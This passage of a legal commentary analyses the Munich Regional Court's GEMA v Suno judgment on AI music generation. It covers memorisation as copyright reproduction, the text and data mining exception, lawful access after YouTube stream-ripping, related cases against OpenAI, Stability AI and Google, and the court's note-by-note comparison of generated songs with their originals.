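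Under their test, GEMA's case would probably be strongest for "Mambo No. 5", which took no more than four plain prompts to extract. "Atemlos" would be less certain, because nobody established how many of the 176 attempts succeeded. A developer could improve its position by making extraction harder, for instance with a filter that blocks known melodies. Under the Munich approach, such a filter might prevent infringing outputs, but the model would still contain the copy.

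### The precedent against OpenAI

The same chamber had developed this reasoning in GEMA v OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025. The suit concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The chamber held that OpenAI's models 4 and 4o had memorised the lyrics and that this was reproduction, because the texts were physically fixed and could be made perceptible indirectly. It did not require anyone to identify a separate set of data for each text inside the model. In Suno, the chamber applied the same two steps to music, so the judgment extends its earlier view to new technology but does not independently support it.

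The evidence in the OpenAI case was easier to assess. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and then requested the chorus or a particular verse. The prompts supplied none of the lyrics, and the chatbot did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. Some tests were less neutral because they used customised versions of the chatbot, with instructions that described it as an expert able to reproduce all song lyrics correctly and completely, but those instructions did not contain the lyrics either.

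The legal conclusion may carry over from lyrics to music, but in music it rests on a harder factual judgment. Anyone can compare two texts and count the matching words, but a melody may return in a different voice or arrangement, and a listener first has to recognise it. Text models are also easier to measure. OpenAI's programming interface could report the probability of each token, so an outsider could make the kind of calculation that would require inside access to Suno's model. Both sides in the OpenAI case also accepted that the chatbot sometimes returns passages identical to its training data, whereas Suno disputed that its outputs proved memorisation.

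An appeal in the OpenAI case went to the Higher Regional Court of Munich (OLG München, 6 U 3662/25 e). As of May 2026, the official Bavarian database listed no decision date.

### Why an English court reached a different result

On 4 November 2025, one week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an AI model was not an infringing copy. Getty, a picture agency, had sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several important issues had dropped out of the case before or during the trial.

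The remaining copyright claim over the model was for secondary infringement, which covers dealings with infringing copies that someone has already made. Getty objected to the import and distribution of the model in the UK. It argued that making the parameters would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them there (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The statute requires an "article" that is an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but Getty lost because the model did not store its photographs.

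The two courts reached opposite results, but on different facts. Getty relied on the copying done to make the model, and the High Court found no memorised photographs in it. The Munich judges had already found that the songs were still in Suno's model. British law also treats electronic storage of a work in any medium as copying, so an English court could well agree with Munich if it had proof of memorisation. Such proof is possible even for Stable Diffusion, which generated the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss.

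The English ruling may also change on appeal. In a separate decision, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She considered it a new and important point of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

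### The dispute among scholars

The Munich view has support from both lawyers and computer scientists. The court cites Wandtke, who had recognised by 2019 that a model could infringe the reproduction right, and von Welser, who wrote in 2024 that it doesn't matter if the fixation consists only of probabilities. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorised training data is a copy of those data under copyright law. The US Copyright Office takes a similar position, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case in support.

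Critics focused on the OpenAI judgment, but their arguments apply equally to Suno. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a blog post published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that the court misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. Cooper's work makes it hard to attribute the result to a lawyer's misunderstanding of the technology. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, Söğüt Atilla-Aydın objects that the court equated latent statistical representations with fixed copies and treated the mere possibility of reconstruction as sufficient, even though the model contains no physical copy.

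That last objection assumes the point in dispute, that stored parameters cannot be a physical copy. An MP3 file does not contain the original sound wave either, and a listener's device has to reconstruct one. The word "incidental" does not help Suno much, because the reproduction right has never depended on an intention to copy. But the criticism does show the weakness of paragraph 278. If reconstruction by any person with any degree of access is enough, the court needs a limit, or a very general model would count as a copy of everything an expert could extract from it. The finding of memorisation is supposed to provide that limit, so the gaps in the evidence for it are more serious.

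Lawyers had hoped that the CJEU would settle the matter in Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher's suit over the Gemini chatbot. The European Copyright Society, an association of scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog described it as reasonable to argue that a model may itself be a copy, but predicted that the CJEU could probably leave the question aside.

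The CJEU now looks likely to leave open whether a model's parameters can be a copy when it decides the Hungarian case against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the trained model, but in a part that he calls hypothetical. He considers the questions about training inadmissible because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The CJEU does not have to follow him. If it does, the Higher Regional Court in Munich could give it the next opportunity by referring the question itself. Both OpenAI and Suno trained on the songs in dispute, so questions about training in their cases would not be hypothetical for the same reason.

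## Whether the text and data mining exception covers training

Any copies of the six songs in Suno's model would be lawful if an exception to copyright allowed them. Suno relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets companies copy protected works for automated analysis without permission or payment. The court accepted that this exception applies to AI training in principle, but held that it does not cover songs that remain in the finished model. It also held that Suno could not have used the exception anyway, because it had circumvented YouTube's protection against downloading (paragraphs 280 to 310).

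### The conditions of the exception

Article 4 of the EU's DSM Directive of 2019 requires every member state to provide the exception, and Germany did so in section 44b UrhG. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. For example, a program that works out how often Schlager songs change key before the last chorus is mining those songs. It needs copies of the songs, and the exception permits those copies.

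A company may mine works for profit if it has lawful access to them, its copies serve the mining, and the rightholder has not reserved the right to mine them. For works available online, a reservation is valid only if it is machine-readable. The company must delete its copies once it no longer needs them for mining.

| Condition | The court's answer for the songs in Suno's model |
|---|---|
| The analysis extracts information | Not met: the model took over the songs themselves (paragraph 292) |
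| The copies serve the analysis | Not met: the copies in the model serve no further analysis (paragraphs 294 and 295) |
| Lawful access | Not met: Suno circumvented the rolling cipher (paragraphs 308 to 310) |
| No reservation of rights | Not decided |
| Deletion after the mining | Not decided |

The court explained why authors receive no payment under this exception (paragraphs 283 and 284). Copyright protects what an author has created but not information about it, so analysing a song does not in itself affect the author's rights. The copies needed for the analysis do affect them, but only a machine uses those copies, and they do not interfere with the author's interest in exploiting the song. The law can therefore allow them without payment. The court thought this justification fails once the song itself can be reproduced from a copy.

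### Preparation, training and use

The court divides the development and use of a model into three phases (paragraph 240). It took the scheme from a 2016 article by the legal scholar Spindler and from the Hamburg Regional Court's 2024 judgment about the image dataset LAION. During preparation, the developer extracts the material and converts it into a machine-readable format. During training, the developer analyses the material and adds descriptive information to it. During use, people enter prompts and receive outputs.

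According to the court, the exception covers the copies a developer needs for preparation but not the further copies that training leaves in the model (paragraph 282). Suppose a researcher scans a songbook to count its chord progressions. She needs the scans for the count, and the resulting table of progressions is information. If her file also contains the whole melody of "Atemlos", that melody is neither a result of the count nor something she needs for further counting.

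This reading still leaves the exception a large role in AI development. The court found that European legislators had thought of AI (paragraph 286), since the European Commission had published a communication on it in April 2018, a year before the directive. Even if they had not, the directive's recitals call for rules that remain suitable for new technology. The German legislature had expressly mentioned machine learning. The court also accepted that a developer may transfer patterns from the training data into a model's parameters (paragraph 291). A model that has learned only how Schlager choruses usually develop would therefore raise no problem under this part of the judgment.

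The chamber had made the same distinction in its OpenAI ruling, which commentators summarised in different ways. Meese (2025) wrote in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the exception did not apply to training the model itself. *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a commentary by the digital policy think tank Open Future, reads the ruling as confirming that the exception permits AI training as long as it does not lead to memorisation. The Suno judgment supports Open Future's reading, because it accepts learned patterns in the parameters and excludes only copies of the works from the exception.

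The confusion arises partly because the court's phases do not match Suno's process well. The court places the addition of descriptive information in the training phase, but Suno joined titles, genres and lyrics to the audio before training began. Training software also has to load its data into working memory repeatedly, and those temporary copies clearly serve the analysis. If the exception ended when training started, it would exclude copies that the court's reasoning allows. The purpose of a copy is therefore a better test than the phase in which it is made, and the court relies on purpose when it explains its result (paragraphs 294 and 295).

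Two further arguments would have strengthened that result. First, the copies that GEMA could attack under German law arose when the finished model was loaded onto servers in Germany. Training was over by then, and the copies were meant to generate music for customers, so even a generous exception for copies made during training would not obviously cover them. Second, a company with a duty to delete its copies when the mining ends can hardly keep them in a product it sells.

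The part of the exception that the court accepted did not help Suno, because Suno had downloaded and prepared the songs in the United States and the court judged those copies under US law. The copies in Germany were the ones in the model, and the exception did not cover them.

### Suno's arguments for a wider exception

Suno argued that the exception was meant to permit every copy made alongside text and data mining. It cited the explanatory memorandum to a 2017 German statute that introduced an earlier exception for scientific research. The court replied that the memorandum concerned only research, and that it said automated analysis needed no permission but copying protected content did (paragraph 298). The court also saw no reason why a national memorandum should determine the meaning of an EU directive. That is a fair objection, but the court had itself cited the same page, at paragraph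 283, for the premise that analysis does not affect copyright.

The wording of Article 4 is a firmer basis for the court's answer. It permits copies "for the purposes of text and data mining", and Suno's argument would extend this to copies that merely result from mining. Suno also denied that the model had memorised the songs at all, so it could hardly explain what purpose the memorised copies served in an analysis.

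The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy (paragraph 299). An analogy requires an unintended gap in the law and comparable competing interests. The court left open whether legislators had overlooked memorisation, because it found the interests too different. It reasoned that authors would lose control over copies of their works without compensation, and that they alone would bear a risk developers had created. The court cited recital 17 of the directive, in which the legislature expected minimal harm to rightholders. This is weak support, since the legislature based that expectation on the exception being limited to scientific research. The argument about risk is stronger, because the developer can choose the training data and inspect the model, while a songwriter can do neither.

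Suno also argued that the directive's support for new technology should bring copies in the model within the exception. The court had relied on that support to include AI training, but it held that the clear wording ruled out including copies in the model (paragraph 297). It added that the recital calling for future-proof rules also calls for a high level of copyright protection.

Suno argued that a duty to obtain licences would unjustifiably restrict a business model that European and German law approve. It invoked the freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the corresponding freedom in the German constitution. The court replied that neither European nor German law allows a business model in which a company helps itself to other people's property, free of charge and for its own profit (paragraph 305). This reply is too broad, because the text and data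 mining exception allows a company to copy protected songs free of charge and profit from the analysis, as the court had just explained. The court's objection applies only to copies outside the exception, so it cannot help decide where the exception ends.

The court had better answers to the constitutional argument. The Charter also protects intellectual property, and Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence (paragraphs 306 and 307). Suno had cited the many lawful uses of AI models and its users' freedom of information and artistic freedom. But the injunction does not prevent other companies from offering models that are licensed or do not infringe copyright, so users would not lose access to the technology as a whole.

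Suno's last argument relied on Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The article requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting reservations of rights, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Suno argued that these duties make sense only if providers may market models without licences for all their training material. It concluded that publishing the summary was all that copyright compliance required.

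The first half of this argument has some merit, because a duty to respect reservations under the text and data mining exception suggests that the exception applies to AI training. But the court had already accepted this, and it does not follow that a model may contain copies of the works. The court held that Article 53 refers to the exception without widening it (paragraph 301). The summary is meant to help rightholders find out what a provider used and enforce their rights, so it would be odd if publishing it took those rights away.

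The Commission's template for the summary has a section on data scraped from websites. Suno inferred that a provider may use such data once it has disclosed them, but the court rejected this too. It also rejected Suno's argument based on the EU's code of practice for these providers, whose copyright chapter states that following the code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright" (paragraph 303). The relevant parts of Article 53 also took effect only on 2 August 2025, after the infringement.

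### If developers cannot prevent memorisation

At paragraph 304 the court says that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training models on copyright-protected data. This statement could have large consequences, but the court cited only a legal commentary on section 44b to support it. The court did not find that preventing memorisation is impossible.

Read literally, the sentence would remove almost all generative AI from the exception. A developer needs the exception only for protected works, and a model trained on enough of them will probably memorise at least one. Suppose that each work has a probability q of being memorised, independently of the others. The probability that a model trained on N works memorises none of them is

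(1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in a million, a model trained on a million works has about a 37% chance of memorising none of them. For five million works, the chance falls to 0.7%. The true figures are unknown and vary from work to work, but the calculation shows how hard it would be to guarantee that a model has memorised no works.

The literal reading also conflicts with the rest of the judgment. The court says the exception applies to AI training, that legislators intended this, and that it covers the copies a developer makes to prepare its data. These statements would mean little if one memorised song made the whole training process unlawful. Applying the sentence to each work separately is more consistent with them. The exception would then cover preparing all the data and learning patterns, but the developer would need a licence for any work the model memorises.

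This narrower reading is still a practical problem for developers, because they learn which works a model has memorised only after training it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the guest post that criticised the OpenAI ruling, argues that treating incidental memorisation as infringement undermines the purpose of the exception. The criticism has some force, since developers cannot fully rely on a permission if they learn its limits only afterwards. But they can reduce the risk by removing duplicate recordings, licensing famous songs and testing the model before release. The author can take none of these steps, which supports the court's decision to place the risk on developers, although that decision makes the exception less useful to them than its wording suggests.

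### Lawful access after stream-ripping

The court gave another reason for refusing the exception, which would have been enough by itself. The exception applies only to works to which the company has lawful access, and Suno had obtained the songs by circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher (paragraphs 308 to 310). Even if a higher court extended the exception to memorised works, Suno would still have to overcome this finding.

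The court gives works that are freely accessible on the internet as an example of lawful access, but it distinguished between access for listening and access for downloading. Anyone may listen to the songs on YouTube free of charge, but the court held that the cipher blocked access for downloading. Suno argued that the cipher could not be an effective protection because Suno had circumvented it. The court answered that the law would not need to prohibit circumvention if technical measures were impossible to circumvent. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg had also treated the rolling cipher as an effective measure in November 2024.

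The distinction between listening and downloading can be challenged, because the directive refers to lawfully accessible works and not to lawful methods of copying. But under Suno's reading, the condition would have little effect on streaming platforms, because a company could break the technical protection of any song it was allowed to play once. Advocate General Szpunar also takes a strict view in his opinion for the CJEU. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for IT professionals, he thinks that developers may not circumvent technical protection or collect training data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

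The result therefore rests on two independent grounds, the nature of the copies in the model and the way Suno obtained the songs. It does not depend on the court's remark about unavoidable memorisation or on its replies to objections about the AI Act and Suno's business model. Both grounds assume that the model contains the songs. If an appeal court found that it does not, GEMA would lose this part of its claim without the court having to consider the exception, because there would be no copies in the model to excuse.

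The lawful access finding is easier for other developers to avoid. A company that trains on purchased recordings, or on files that their owners offer for download, does not have Suno's access problem, but it would still have to deal with memorisation and any reservation of rights.

### The reservation of rights

The court did not decide whether anyone had validly reserved the right to mine the six songs, because the exception had already failed on other grounds. The possible reservations were in the imprint of GEMA's website (the page of legal information that German websites must provide), YouTube's terms of use and YouTube's robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that automated programs should not visit.

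GEMA would have had some difficulty relying on the reservation of rights in its website's imprint. Suno took the recordings from YouTube, and a program that downloads from YouTube does not need to visit GEMA's website. Suno had also downloaded the songs by mid-2024, but the writers and publishers only began signing their supplementary agreements on AI in September 2024. Unless GEMA's earlier contracts gave it the necessary rights, Suno could object that GEMA was not yet entitled to reserve them.

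YouTube's terms of use and robots.txt file were at least in the right place, but the exception requires a reservation by the rightholder. GEMA would therefore have had to show that YouTube's restrictions also counted as a declaration on behalf of the composers who wrote the songs. The form of the terms could be a further obstacle, because they are ordinary prose written for people, whereas software can easily read a robots.txt file.

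Szpunar's view of what form a reservation can take would help rightholders. According to Cornelißen, he names robots.txt as a common way to declare a reservation and also accepts Google-Extended, Google's mechanism for refusing AI uses. Even terms of use could suffice if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can interpret them reliably. Under this test, more reservations would become valid as language software improves. Courts would also have to establish what crawlers could interpret at the time of the copying, which in Suno's case was 2023 and 2024.

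The open question matters more for future training than for Suno. Under the Munich reading, a developer with lawful access to GEMA's repertoire can train on it without a licence if the model memorises nothing and there is no valid reservation of rights. GEMA therefore cannot rely on the Suno judgment alone to demand payment for all training on its members' music.

### The Hamburg ruling on LAION

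The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg considered the exception in a ruling of 10 December 2025. A photographer had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset of images and descriptions for training AI models, for copying one of his pictures. The Munich judges cite the Hamburg ruling to support their view that the exception applies to AI training (paragraph 285).

The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains that the Hamburg court expressly limited its reasoning to measures taken before training. The court deliberately did not decide whether the later training of generative models falls within the exception. The ruling is therefore good authority that developers may copy works to prepare a dataset, but it does not show that training itself is lawful or that memorised works are outside the exception.

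The two rulings are compatible. LAION had built a dataset, so the court in that case did not have to decide whether a model contained the photograph. GEMA challenged copies of songs in a finished model. A court could therefore allow the collection of images for analysis and still prohibit a model that can reproduce one of them.

### Like Company v Google at the EU Court of Justice

The CJEU could settle the exception's limits for the whole EU in Like Company v Google, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news websites, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot repeatedly reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court sent the CJEU four questions in April 2025. Two are about training, including whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and two are about the chatbot's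 answers.

Gemini can retrieve current web pages to answer a question, so the dispute over its answers is mostly about articles the chatbot looks up. Suno's generator, by contrast, had to produce the songs from its parameters. The publisher Like Company also relies on a different right, which protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications.

Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training, partly because of the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles and partly because, he argued, training is not an online use of a press publication. He still gave his view on them for completeness. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers that the exception generally permits the free use of protected works to train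 a large language model.

This agrees with the Munich court's starting point. It does not by itself contradict the court's conclusion, because a general permission to train can still have a limit for works that a model memorises. In his opinion, Szpunar treats the trained model separately from training and the stages before it. He also says that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

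Szpunar also considers whether the exception passes the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's interests. He concludes that the test does not require reading the exception more narrowly for AI training. GEMA could still argue that a generator able to produce a recognisable "Atemlos" interferes with the song's normal exploitation in a way that learning general patterns does not.

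Szpunar distinguishes between the facts in an article and the way its author expressed them when he considers a chatbot's answers. An answer may infringe the publisher's reproduction right if it recognisably reuses so much of the expression that the user no longer needs the original. Unlawful access to the article, for instance by circumventing a paywall, can also lead to infringement. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures against them. The emphasis on access fits the Munich court's treatment of stream-ripping, although Szpunar was discussing articles that a chatbot retrieves, not songs in a training set.

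The CJEU heard the case on 10 March 2026 and had not ruled by late November, when Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed it as under deliberation. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had called the case an opportunity to define the conditions under which AI training is permitted. If the judges follow Szpunar and leave the training questions unanswered, the Munich court's reading will remain open to challenge on appeal.

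If they do answer, their interpretation will bind other national courts that face a similar problem. A ruling that the exception covers training in general would not change the Munich result, because the Munich judges said the same. If the ruling also extended the exception to works memorised in a model, it would remove the judges' main reason for refusing the exception, and Suno's case would then depend on whether it had lawful access to the songs.

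## When a generated song is too close to the original

GEMA also sued over the recordings Suno generated. None of them was identical to an original, so the court had to decide how much of a song can change before its composer loses the right to object. LG München I compared each output with its original section by section (paragraphs 317 to 367) and found all six too close. The finding of memorisation rests on the same comparison, so a mistake in it would affect both that finding and the claim over the outputs.

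### Altered versions and sufficient distance

Under Section 23 UrhG, nobody may publish or exploit an altered version of a work, including an altered melody, without the author's consent. But a composer may use an existing song as a starting point if the new one keeps a sufficient distance from it. The court took its test for sufficient distance from a 2022 BGH decision about the design of the Porsche 911. The elements that qualify the original for copyright protection must no longer be recognisable in the new work (paragraph 206).

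The test is whether the generated song contains creative elements of the original, not whether the two songs make the same overall impression. The CJEU took this approach in Mio, a December 2025 ruling on furniture design. Even a small part can be enough if it expresses the author's own creativity (paragraph 321). A new singer, a longer intro and a faster beat therefore do not prevent infringement if the chorus has the original melody.

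Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" passed the test, although its refrain repeats a riff that anyone who knows Pérez Prado's 1949 recording can recognise. Suno's own expert described the riff's octave basses as standard in Cuban piano music and traced its rhythm to ordinary mambo accompaniments. The court concluded that the song's writers had taken only a generic riff, so their refrain kept a sufficient distance from Prado's composition (paragraph 207). A recognisable similarity to an older song can therefore infringe only if the recognisable part is itself protected.

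### Style, chords and melody

The creative part of a song can lie in its melody, rhythm, tempo, harmony, arrangement or use of instruments. Copyright does not cover the ordinary craft of composing, such as very simple runs of notes and familiar rhythms (paragraph 183). A genre consists largely of such conventions, so anyone can use the steady bass drum of disco or a common chord sequence. The court called the main chord sequence of "Daddy Cool" well known but protected the song for the way Farian had combined it with other elements (paragraph 191). US law also leaves common chord sequences free but can protect a creative selection and arrangement of them (paragraph 431).

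Suno argued that the originals were themselves derivative. It pointed out that the verse melodies of "Forever Young" and Cat Stevens's "Wild World" both descend, but the court saw no relevant similarity in that (paragraph 202). "Atemlos" has "oho" calls much like those in "Festival der Liebe", a 1973 Schlager hit, but on different notes (paragraph 188). If Suno's outputs had resembled the originals only this much, GEMA would have lost.

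### "Forever Young": nearly the same melody

The verse melody of "Forever Young" is in C major and repeatedly falls by a third, or two steps in the scale, from G to E, then from F to D, then from E to C. A listener would expect it to end on G, but it drops another third, from C to A, and stays there. The court called this unresolved ending a "melodic question mark" (paragraph 203).

Suno's output has the same falling thirds and the same question mark as the original. The court found only one difference in the verse melody, an auxiliary note in bar 4 (paragraph 358). It also found only one in the chorus, where the original falls to A in bar 31 while the output stays on C. Both notes belong to the underlying F major chord, so the change is hard to hear (paragraph 360).

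The chords differ a little more. At the end of the verse phrases, the output skips an A minor chord and goes straight to G major, a simplification that also appears later in the original, in the chorus. The output also has a slightly blurred D major chord in several places where the original has D minor.

McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who compares songs for copyright disputes, thought this last chord would jar on anyone who knows the song well (*The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*, 2026). The court thought the chord hardly mattered, because the surrounding melody and harmony do not support it. Both observations can be true, since a listener has to recognise the song before noticing that one of its chords is wrong.

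The arrangement changes most. The output doubles the beat, which makes the ballad less calm, and its intro is twice as long, so every later section starts about 15 seconds late. It lacks the trumpet solo at the end of the original but has a different synthetic trumpet melody after the first chorus. The vocal melody is almost unchanged, so the finding for this song is secure.

### "Daddy Cool": larger changes

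Farian made "Daddy Cool" from very little material. Its verse and chorus last eight bars each and consist of repeated four-bar phrases. In the verse, a low male voice sings a short motif and a female choir answers it. The choir takes over in the chorus, which starts on the beat, while the verse motifs start just after it. The court described the exchange between the voice and the choir as a dialogue of question and answer, and considered it the song's most creative feature (paragraph 190).

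The output has the same dialogue and the same contrast between verse and chorus, but its notes differ from the original more often than in the case of "Forever Young". Just before the end of the first verse phrase, the original stays on C while the output has E flat. The choir's answer also has some different notes but exactly the same rhythm. The court found only minimal changes in the chorus.

The original repeats the chords F minor, E flat major, C minor and F minor. The output replaces C minor with B flat major at first and with C major later. Its bass riff is simpler, its strings play different lines, and a keyboard replaces the original's funk guitar. The court still found the output to be a simplified but complete version of the song (paragraph 335).

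The dialogue is weak support for that finding. Question and answer is a common device in popular music, and a composer who writes a new exchange with different notes has taken only an idea. The vocal parts are better evidence, because the output follows Farian's notes through most of the chorus and his exact rhythm in the choir's answers.

Suno could still challenge this comparison on appeal. Its expert rated the vocals as having very little creativity and found more in the string parts, where the output differs most from the original. If an appeal court agreed with him, it would have to check whether the output still contains the particular notes that make the vocals creative.

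McBrearty also noticed that the output's C major chord, which he heard as C7, is the more conventional choice. He suggested that the model had produced an expected chord rather than one that would point to memorisation. But after examining the notation for "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", he still considered the outputs very close to the originals. He wrote that much of the material is commonplace, but that a long run of commonplace gestures in the same order "stops being trite as a series". His view is credible because he doubts the court's finding of memorisation and has no evident reason to exaggerate the likeness.

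### The other four songs

| Song | What returned in the output | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | All four sections, with the same build-up from one to the next; key and tempo; verse rhythm; an almost identical chorus melody, with its unusual phrase endings on G sharp minor | Some verse notes; one missing chord change; no octave leap before the chorus; no intro or short outro |
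| "Rasputin" | The rhythm of verse and chorus; the contrast between a folk-like verse and a bluesy chorus; repeated notes at the start of the chorus, then a falling line | The chorus melody and its key; most of the drums, balalaika and string riffs |
| "Big in Japan" | A verse melody that matches note for note; the falling motif F–E–D; the large leaps and closing triplet of the chorus | Small changes to the verse rhythm; slower chord changes before the chorus; much plainer synthesiser riffs |
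| "Mambo No. 5", refrain | The repeated two-bar motif, with its five-note lead-in; a bass that alternates between two notes | A few melody notes, some of which sound slightly flat; a partly lower bass with extra notes; no Prado samples |

The court counted "Rasputin" among the five songs about which it had no doubt (paragraph 324), but its own comparison supports less certainty. The second part of the verse clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim". The court therefore found the creativity of "Rasputin" mainly in how it joins this material to a new chorus, with a shift from B minor to B major (paragraphs 194 to 196).

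In the output, the chorus moves to D major instead and has a partly different melody. The court said that this melody works as a second, lower voice to the original, and that the original therefore remains present (paragraph 345). This is the least convincing step in the comparison, because a harmony part can remind a listener of the main tune without the tune being audible. The shared rhythm and the joining of verse and chorus are stronger grounds, and GEMA would probably have to rely on them on appeal.

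### What followed from the prompts

Suno argued that any similarities involved unprotected elements, so the outputs were free new works (paragraph 97). It also argued that the lyrics in GEMA's prompts had shaped the music, but that does not explain why the pitches match in "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan".

The argument that the lyrics explain the similarities is stronger where the court relied on rhythm, because the judges accepted that words can influence rhythm. Some of the shared rhythm in "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin" could therefore come from the lyrics. But the lyrics do not require every part of the rhythm, such as the pause after the first two notes of the "Daddy Cool" chorus.

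The court also noted that the outputs for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" come close to the cool synthesiser sound of the originals (paragraphs 354 and 360). This should count for little, because GEMA had asked for "80s, Synth pop" in both prompts, and producing a requested style does not by itself amount to copying a song.

### Listening, notation and experts

The legal standard for a changed piece of music is whether an average listener recognises the original in it. The judges said they were average listeners themselves and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on the question (paragraph 323). Whether the originals were creative enough for protection is a separate question, judged by the standard of a person reasonably familiar with music. The judges said they met this standard too (paragraph 184).

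Refusing an expert on recognition is reasonable, since a specialist may hear connections that ordinary listeners miss. But an average listener can recognise a song from its lyrics or the singer's voice, and the suit concerned neither. The outputs contain the original lyrics, which alone could make someone think of "Daddy Cool" whatever the tune. GEMA has also said that the voices in the outputs closely resemble those of the best-known performers.

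Suno's lawyers asked at the hearing for a comparison of plain piano versions, according to an account that McBrearty cites. He thought this was a sensible objection. A piano version would remove the words and voices so that listeners could concentrate on melody and harmony, though it would also remove any creative use of instruments. Playing such versions alongside the full recordings would have made the court's finding more reliable.

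The judges listened to the songs and also studied notation and private expert reports, five from GEMA and one from Suno. McBrearty, writing before the reasons were public, believed that they had relied on unaided listening. The notation came mainly from one of GEMA's reports, which the judges considered the most complete, although PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) describes the result as the chamber's own musicological analysis. The judges said that Suno's transcription differed only at isolated points (paragraph 323). Readers can compare the songs themselves using the recordings and notation on GEMA's *Sound files & Leadsheets* page.

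Suno's expert partly helped GEMA by finding at least some creativity in five of the six songs. The court reports no such concession for "Rasputin". In "Forever Young", he identified the intro and the closing trumpet melody as creative, and Suno argued that the output contained neither (paragraphs 204 and 362). This argument did not help Suno, because a composer can object to the use of one creative part even if others are missing. In "Big in Japan", the expert also considered the vocal melody creative, and the output follows that melody closely.

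A neutral expert could still have helped to separate creative elements from commonplace ones, especially in "Daddy Cool". The expert might also have caught a slip in the court's reasons. The court states at paragraph 336 that one verse variation in the "Daddy Cool" output ends on F sharp major, but at paragraph 339 that it ends on F minor, the song's key.

### The claim that the outputs distorted the songs

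GEMA also argued that the changes distorted the works under section 14 UrhG, which lets authors object to distortions that endanger their personal or intellectual interests in a work. This is consistent with its claim that the songs were recognisable, because listeners must recognise a work to hear a distortion of it. Suno denied any distortion. The court did not decide this point because GEMA was already entitled to an injunction for the unauthorised reproduction and communication to the public of the altered versions (paragraph 407).

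The question could arise again even if music generators are licensed. A composer might accept payment for altered versions in general and still object to one that makes a serious song ridiculous. The court gave no guidance on how bad an output would have to be for such an objection to succeed.

### Which uses remain free

Under the court's test, a user may ask for a Schlager song or an 80s synth-pop ballad, and the result may have the tempo, instruments and common chords of that style. It may also use the idea behind a particular hit, such as a chorus that lists names, if it has its own melody and structure. A new tune for existing lyrics does not infringe the composer's right in the old tune, but the lyricist can still object to the use of the words.

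A recognisable altered version may also be lawful under a separate exception, such as parody or pastiche. The court does not report that Suno raised such a defence. It would have been difficult to argue for outputs that follow a song from verse to chorus without evident comment on it.

The test is harder to apply when the original is obscure. Most people in Germany would notice if a generator returned "Atemlos", but a user who receives the melody of a little-known album track may think it is new. The court compared the songs side by side, so an output would not count as a free new work just because the original is little known. A developer can search its training data for close matches before releasing an output, but the user usually has no way to check.

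## Who is responsible for an output, and when it reaches a public

Suno argued that the user alone was responsible for an output. The users in this case were GEMA's own staff and lawyers, so by Suno's argument GEMA had copied its own members' works with software that Suno only supplied. But a user who cannot tell that a generated song contains someone else's melody is in a poor position to take responsibility for it.

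### Who controls the copying

Generating a song creates copies in Germany in two places. The edge servers store the song while the model is still producing it, and the user's device loads it into working memory (paragraph 397). To decide who makes these copies, LG München I followed the BGH, which applies the criminal-law rules on perpetrators and accomplices to the reproduction right. The perpetrator is the person with control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*), roughly whoever decides whether and how it happens. In Manhattan Bridge, the BGH also described the maker of a copy as the person who technically brings about its physical fixation.

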